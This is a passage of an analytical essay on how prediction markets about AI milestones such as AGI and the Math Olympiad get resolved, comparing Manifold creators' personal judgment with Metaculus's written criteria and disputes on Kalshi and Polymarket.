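Real-money exchanges do face stricter rules, as the commenter said. *The Right to Ask a Question*, a July 2026 essay on whether Polymarket could let users create markets, explains that a US exchange relying on a third party to calculate a settlement should check that the third party limits the opportunity and incentive to manipulate the settlement. But real money doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) considers systems in which some of the people who vote on disputed outcomes may hold positions in the market. Such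 systems can confiscate a dishonest voter's deposit, but this deters cheating only if the deposit is large enough compared with the possible gain.

### How far reputation helps

On Manifold, a creator's reputation has to substitute for that deposit. A Manifold employee who replied to the LessWrong critic in 2022 estimated that creator resolution works more than 95% of the time, and said he could count the untrustworthy markets on one hand. He gave no data, and there seems to be no public count of misresolved AI markets.

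For comparison, *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% where a sports official supplied the result and 1.01% where the contract had no identifiable source. These figures suggest disputes are more common when nobody outside the market supplies the answer. They measure disputes rather than wrong verdicts, so they can't confirm or refute the 95% estimate.

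Reputation keeps creators honest only if traders can tell when one has cheated. After Manifold's launch, a commenter pointed out that nobody can check whether someone enjoyed a trip to Miami, so confirming a suspicion of cheating would take a long time.

If each of a creator's markets had a 30% chance of resolving YES under honest judgment, but the creator resolved one in ten as YES regardless, the rate of YES verdicts would rise to 37%. By a rough calculation, traders would need to see about 170 resolved markets before that gap was twice the typical random error, and a creator's market on the arrival of AGI may resolve only once.

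One of Manifold's founders admitted that personal questions are harder to audit, but expected them to attract less trading and so offer less profit to cheats. One exception is Alexander's film market, which attracted heavy trading.

Traders can still learn something from a creator's other verdicts. Before the AGI market resolves, they can look at how Reeves resolved two questions about whether OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 make "egregious errors". Manifold also introduced reviews of creators' resolutions. Grugett advises anyone who disagrees with a verdict to stop betting in that creator's markets, though this doesn't return the mana they have already lost.

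### Giving someone else the decision

The simplest remedy is for the creator not to trade, as Pfau promised in his forecasting market. The creator then can't profit directly from a false verdict, unless they bet through a second account. But they would still have opinions about AI and could still reinterpret the question. The remedy would also lead people like Reeves to create fewer markets.

Another option is an arbiter with no money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted $1,000 from another forum user and agreed to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, will decide on a set date that year whether there is "convincing evidence" of an operational AGI. The other bettor listed some requirements, including solving hard unsolved mathematics problems and holding up against hostile questioning, but called the list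 a "moving goalpost" that only Kumar could move. Neither bettor can win by redefining AGI, but both have to predict Kumar's standards and need him to remain available and willing to judge.

Moderators can correct a bad verdict, but their rules help least with opinion markets, because almost any verdict is defensible when the criteria are "my opinion". Manifold tells moderators to correct a "blatant" misresolution, meaning one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria, and to leave a defensible verdict alone, even a poorly defended one. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous verdict gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

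Xmarket, another prediction site, gives traders more say. According to its *Resolving markets*, a creator only proposes an outcome, traders have 24 hours to dispute it, and moderators make the final decision. This takes moderators' time, and they still can't verify what the creator really thinks.

### Side markets and AI referees

Traders who distrust a creator can bet in a side market on whether the creator will resolve fairly. The side market's price gives an estimate of how likely that is, and traders can use the market to hedge. Reeves suggested a side market on whether his AGI market and a rival version by Primer would resolve differently. But someone has to resolve the side market too. One market listed by Accrue attracted 11 traders to bet on whether Isaac King would correctly resolve a second market. The second was on whether Zorn would correctly resolve a third, and the third was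 on whether King would correctly resolve a fourth.

By February 2025, Manifold had an AI tool that turned creators' comments into updates to the market description, to keep the criteria up to date. A user tested how often this happened with the market *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, which resolved at 50%. The updates can also overstate what a creator has decided. When Reeves wrote that the DeepMind paper "does a good job defining AGI", the tool recorded that the market's definition would be based on the paper. Reeves had already told traders not to believe the automatic updates.

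Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* uses an AI to add, clarify and resolve answers. In the March 2026 copy, a trader had asked the AI to specify which countries must sign an agreement restricting AI research. The AI explained that any two of eight major powers would count, but it rewrote the answer's title to require the United States and China. A treaty between Britain and France would meet the criteria in the explanation but not the title. The AI made the criteria contradictory even though it had no shares to protect.

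### Doing without a verdict

A market can also settle at its own closing price, so that nobody has to judge the outcome. Manifold's *Self-resolving*, a guide to such markets, warns that nothing then ties the payout to the question. Traders profit by guessing what other traders will do. Reeves ran such a market on whether Joe Biden would still be president at the end of October 2022. Biden was, but Accrue lists the market as resolved at 81%.

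The guide's preferred design is to have someone judge the real question with some fixed probability and otherwise cancel the market. With a 10% chance of real judgment, honest trading still earns a profit on average, but only a tenth as much. The trader who expected to make M20 on the detective-novel market would now expect M2. The design saves effort when an answer takes a lot of work to find, as with a long Turing test, but it doesn't make the judge any more trustworthy.

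Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, worked out a way to reward honest forecasts without ever learning the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and each report a probability. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the truth. Each earlier forecaster gets a payment based on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs:

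payment = r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own, and r is the final one. A forecaster who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% earns about 0.16 units if the final forecast is 70%, and loses the same amount if it is 30%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and has some information of their own, so an earlier forecaster's best guess of the final number is their own honest probability. An earlier forecaster might still exaggerate to pull later ones toward a more confident answer, which would pay better. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggerating stops being worthwhile once enough people with independent information come afterward. The last few forecasters don't have enough people after them, so they receive a flat fee instead.

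The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, starts from the same prior beliefs and has information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that the shared prior is necessary for such a market to be truthful. Traders in AGI markets don't share a definition of AGI, so they are unlikely to share a prior. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments with real forecasters to future work.

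## Personal judgment compared with written criteria

On Metaculus, the site's staff resolve public questions, rather than the people who asked them. The rules are meant to leave the staff as little discretion as possible.

### How Metaculus writes and resolves questions

Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a question, but volunteer moderators elected by users review it before it goes live. Under the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the criteria should "leave little room for discretion". Writers should define their terms, say what happens in borderline cases, and name a fallback in case a data source disappears.

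Question writers should also apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say for certain how a question will resolve. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because a clairvoyant could see everything the AI ever does and still not know which goals to count. Metaculus suggests replacing a question like this with several narrower ones.

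Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, although it makes exceptions for important ones. Scott Alexander's film market would exceed this limit, since watching the film alone would take longer.

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, which two careful readers should understand in the same way. If nobody can establish what happened, the admins resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, they annul it. Forecasters get no accuracy score in either case. The admins can clarify a question while it is open, but they try not to change its meaning, because that would hurt forecasters who had read the original correctly. Under Metaculus' *Community Guidelines*, anyone who argues for a particular resolution is expected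 to mention what they stand to gain from it.

Metaculus leaves some room for personal judgment. For a few especially important questions, it appoints a Resolution Council, which can be a single person. Users can also create private questions, such as whether they will enjoy moving to Miami, invite up to 19 other people to forecast, and resolve the questions themselves. Private questions don't affect anyone's public score.

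### Two definitions of AGI

The site's best-known attempt to define a vague AI milestone is a pair of questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a system that can pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. A harder companion question drops "weakly" from the title, and its tests need only be passable by some humans. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces part of the harder question's wording as of March 2026.

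| Question | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met, training data unknown |
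| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| General AI | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the AI | No known demonstration |
| General AI | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No known demonstration |
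| General AI | Average at least 90% on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many academic and professional subjects | Met |
| General AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark with its first answer | Probably within reach, but labs rarely report it |

Each question also requires a single "unified" system, so that four specialized programs joined together don't qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or describe its progress in the game.

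On October 26, 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. A year earlier, the medians were October 17, 2027 and June 2033. Over that year, the forecast for general AI, the harder milestone, moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the forecast for weakly general AI moved only about six weeks earlier.

One explanation is that the easier question now depends on tests that few people have a reason to run. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the question's four items as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to meet all four. AI labs also don't usually publish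 how many SAT exams were in their training data, so an outsider can't confirm that a model was trained on fewer than ten.

It is harder to decide whether an AI has passed the Turing test. In the best-known experiment with GPT-4.5, ordinary volunteers judged five-minute text chats, but Metaculus's admins have interpreted the Loebner condition as requiring judges who are reasonably well informed and trying to catch the machine. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so it can't be used to settle the question. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025.

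The robot item in the harder question still looks some way off, though progress has been fast. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether its models could operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone, and people using it as an assistant needed 181 minutes. By May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one in under ten minutes. It still had trouble repositioning a ball, which is a much cruder job than assembling the small parts of a model car.

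### The judgment inside the rules

Even these long criteria leave a good deal to someone's judgment. A single Turing test is enough for the harder question if it is well designed "to the estimation of Metaculus Admins". The robot must assemble the car "satisfactorily", and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question for betting, gives three ways to resolve it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses in good faith, can decide by majority vote. Metaculus's current guidelines tell question writers never to give authors this kind of power.

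More detailed criteria help, but someone still has to judge whether they were met. A later Metaculus question defines AGI by a Turing test alone. The test requires expert judges and expert human competitors, and at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of those competitors. The admins still have to decide whether the test was well designed and whether anyone cheated.

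Deciding that an event counted also takes time. On October 26, 2026, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI would be September 23, 2026 or earlier. Giving some probability to past dates can be sensible, because Metaculus asks when a system met the criteria and may only determine that later. Some forecasters may also not have updated their forecasts.

### Checkable answers and relevant questions

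When a market resolves to its creator's judgment, people can ask the question they care about, but the answer depends on the creator. Others can check an answer based on written criteria, though the criteria may end up measuring something different from what people wanted to know.

The criteria in the two AGI questions could pass a system that isn't AGI or fail one that is. Nearly every item is a short task, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do a week's work in an office. Another system might be able to do any office work but fail because it couldn't build a model Ferrari.

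When a market resolves to one person's opinion, the outcome can depend on whose opinion it uses, as reactions to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed. Siegler reported in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. A market would have resolved YES that week if it used Huang's opinion, but not if it used Marcus's. Neither remark resolved a question on Metaculus, because neither man had said that Astra met the listed criteria.

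In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator will judge whether the system that meets the written criteria of the harder Metaculus question is AGI. The market can resolve only after that question does. It resolves NO if the creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI and YES if calling it AGI feels absurd. For anything in between, the creator may poll a couple of AI safety researchers they like and resolve to the average. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether some fundamental limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines, or whether it only needs more scale and resources.

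The price was 76% on April 19, 2026, so traders expected the criteria to admit something that the creator wouldn't call AGI, though only seven people had traded. Resolving to the creator's opinion is still sensible here, because the question is whether the written test captures what people mean by AGI, and another checklist couldn't settle that.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* combines personal judgment and written criteria less successfully. Its creator linked to the weaker Metaculus question, whose median forecast was then October 18, 2025, but wrote that industry experts had to agree that weak AGI had arrived. Several traders studied the Metaculus criteria anyway. One bet NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, and another thought labs would never remove SAT questions from their training data just to satisfy Metaculus.

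The creator then explained that none of this was decisive. The market would resolve YES if the creator believed a system qualified and most industry experts agreed, with their agreement judged by "common sense". The creator expected a system to deserve the name but was betting NO because they thought the experts wouldn't recognize it. One trader objected that asking people in the industry was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another asked whether a system that experts called weak AGI would count if it definitely couldn't play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

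The market stood at 29% on March 15, 2025, with 268 traders. The creator was due to rule on January 1, 2026. The verdict is unconfirmed, but NO seems much more likely than YES. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved No, and the weaker AGI question was still open in October 2026. The absence of a claim from a lab isn't conclusive, since experts could have agreed that weak AGI had been achieved without one.

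### The Olympiad market

The clearest success for a named judge is the Manifold market on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by the end of 2025. It came from a public disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In February 2022 Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) from 2022 to 2025 could solve that contest's hardest problem, and perhaps 8% that one could win gold. Yudkowsky had given at least 16% to AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold, but then noticed that the challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a true prediction count as false, and restated the forecast as whether the technical capability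 would exist by the end of 2025.

The market's creator summarized the two positions as a probability of under 8% and one of over 16% that an AI built before the contest would win gold. The market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano later corrected the qualifying years to 2023, 2024 and 2025.

As new reasoning models came out, the price rose above 80%, and a trader called AdamK proposed testing OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 Olympiad problems, which could give an answer within a week. AdamK thought a gold-level score should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems, and wanted Christiano or Yudkowsky to concede without waiting for the next contest.

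Eric Neyman, who had bought M10,000 of NO, disagreed because the description said the AI had to be built before the Olympiad it was tested on. Another trader explained that a model trained after a contest may have seen the problems and solutions, and that building it first is the surest way to rule that out. AdamK replied that the judges could decide the bet was settled "at least in spirit". This worried a trader on the YES side, who could imagine a judge saying that the prediction had come true in spirit but not by the letter of the bet.

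Christiano then said in the discussion, "At this point I'd judge based only on the 2025 IMO." He explained that the criterion had always been an AI built before the contest, and that Yudkowsky would probably agree. This settled the dispute months before the contest, while traders could still change their positions.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard by solving the same five of the six problems, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. Both models failed on problem 6, which *hurtling through 2026* also mentions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives DeepMind's score as 35 out of 42. Christiano had therefore been too skeptical about gold. He had thought an AI was even less likely to solve the hardest problem, and that didn't happen.

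Under the market's rules, a gold medal counted only if Christiano or Yudkowsky accepted it. Manifold, which managed the market by then, resolved it on December 9, 2025, nearly five months after the contest. The results point to YES, though it is unclear which acknowledgment Manifold relied on or why it waited so long.

The judges had an easier job here than they would with AGI. The Olympiad has its own problems and marking scheme, so they only had to decide which attempts were eligible. It also helped that one of them was willing to answer a trader's question.

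### When written rules go wrong

Real-money sites have strong reasons to write careful rules, but those rules still cause problems. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a staff member decides whether events satisfy the criteria. Its market "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" could resolve to yes only if the government acted through a law or an executive order. In 2022 the Biden administration announced broad debt relief but used neither, so traders who had correctly predicted the announcement lost money.

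A trader raised this case in reply to the LessWrong critic, arguing that more detailed rules can differ from the headline in more ways. The example is imperfect because the courts blocked the plan before it cancelled any debt, so Kalshi's rules arguably led to the right answer for the wrong reason.

Polymarket has holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes by voting on the outcome. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each voter has a reason to vote the way they expect everyone else to, which usually means voting for the truth.

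The truth was less clear when traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. He had vowed not to until the war was over. According to Astral Codex Ten, traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would wear one in any given month. Zelensky wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, but most news organizations wouldn't call it a suit, and the voters ruled that it wasn't one. Over the next few months he wore more borderline outfits, and reporters began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the media, which now disagreed. They switched sides several times before settling on NO. A menswear writer said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

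Traders in Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* had a similar worry. One clause let a hint count, and a news report suggested that OpenAI executives might hint at AGI to get out of a contract. The market could then resolve YES even if everyone agreed that OpenAI hadn't built AGI. One trader was confident that the creator cared about actual AGI and wouldn't have allowed this. But the creator had deleted the account, and nobody knew how literally a replacement would read the clause.

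### How much to write down

Manifold's defenders accept that its questions are often vague. An employee who answered the critic in 2022 argued that asking what you want to know often conflicts with defining the question fully in advance. Someone will have to interpret the result, and the employee thought the person who asked was the best choice. Other traders added that Metaculus's long criteria take time to write and read. If Manifold demanded the same precision, many people wouldn't bother to ask their questions, including some useful ones.

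The critic had already pointed out that stock markets let people bet on Google's profits but not on its effect on society, which may matter more but is much harder to define. A creator who must use judgment should at least say so and explain how they would resolve different cases. When an odd case comes up, the creator should answer the question as written, even if they wish they had worded it differently.

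An engineer at Manifold largely agreed with the critic, and thought subjective resolution was good for bets among friends on personal events but bad for questions with a larger audience. This seems right for most markets on AI milestones, because strangers read their prices as forecasts. The engineer's view is less convincing when nobody cares about the only precise version of a question. Metaculus's review doesn't remove the problem either, since many of its questions still resolve as Ambiguous.

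A forecaster in another forum debate proposed a reasonable compromise, which was to follow the wording when it is clear, even if the result is annoying, and otherwise to follow the author's intent. This supports Kalshi's reading of its student-debt rules, but it doesn't settle the suit market, because people could reasonably disagree about both the word and the intent.

A creator can also write down part of the judgment. In Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, the creator listed the tasks and promised to resolve the market based on when one AI did more than five of them for the creator without much prompting effort. The list reflects one person's needs, but traders could ask to see the evidence, because the creator promised to post the conversations with the AI on request. The creator also promised to keep less than M50 invested. On November 11, 2025, the market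 resolved YES for "before 2026" and NO for "before 2025".

After reviewing the disputes on Polymarket and Kalshi, Alexander wrote in 2026 that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". Alexander's preferred remedy was to have language models write the criteria, since they can be trained on good examples and will list pages of edge cases, though Alexander also expected that one would eventually hallucinate.

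There is some evidence that this could work. Researchers who built an automated question writer estimated that about 96% of its questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that it resolved about 95% of them correctly. But a system that picks its own questions can avoid the difficult ones. Listing more edge cases also wouldn't settle whether building a model Ferrari is a good test of AGI.

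By November, Alexander had lost patience with written criteria, complaining in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Alexander is more hopeful about AI forecasters. Because no bets have to be paid out, they can give a probability even for a question that no market could settle. But nobody can score that forecast if the outcome can't be determined.
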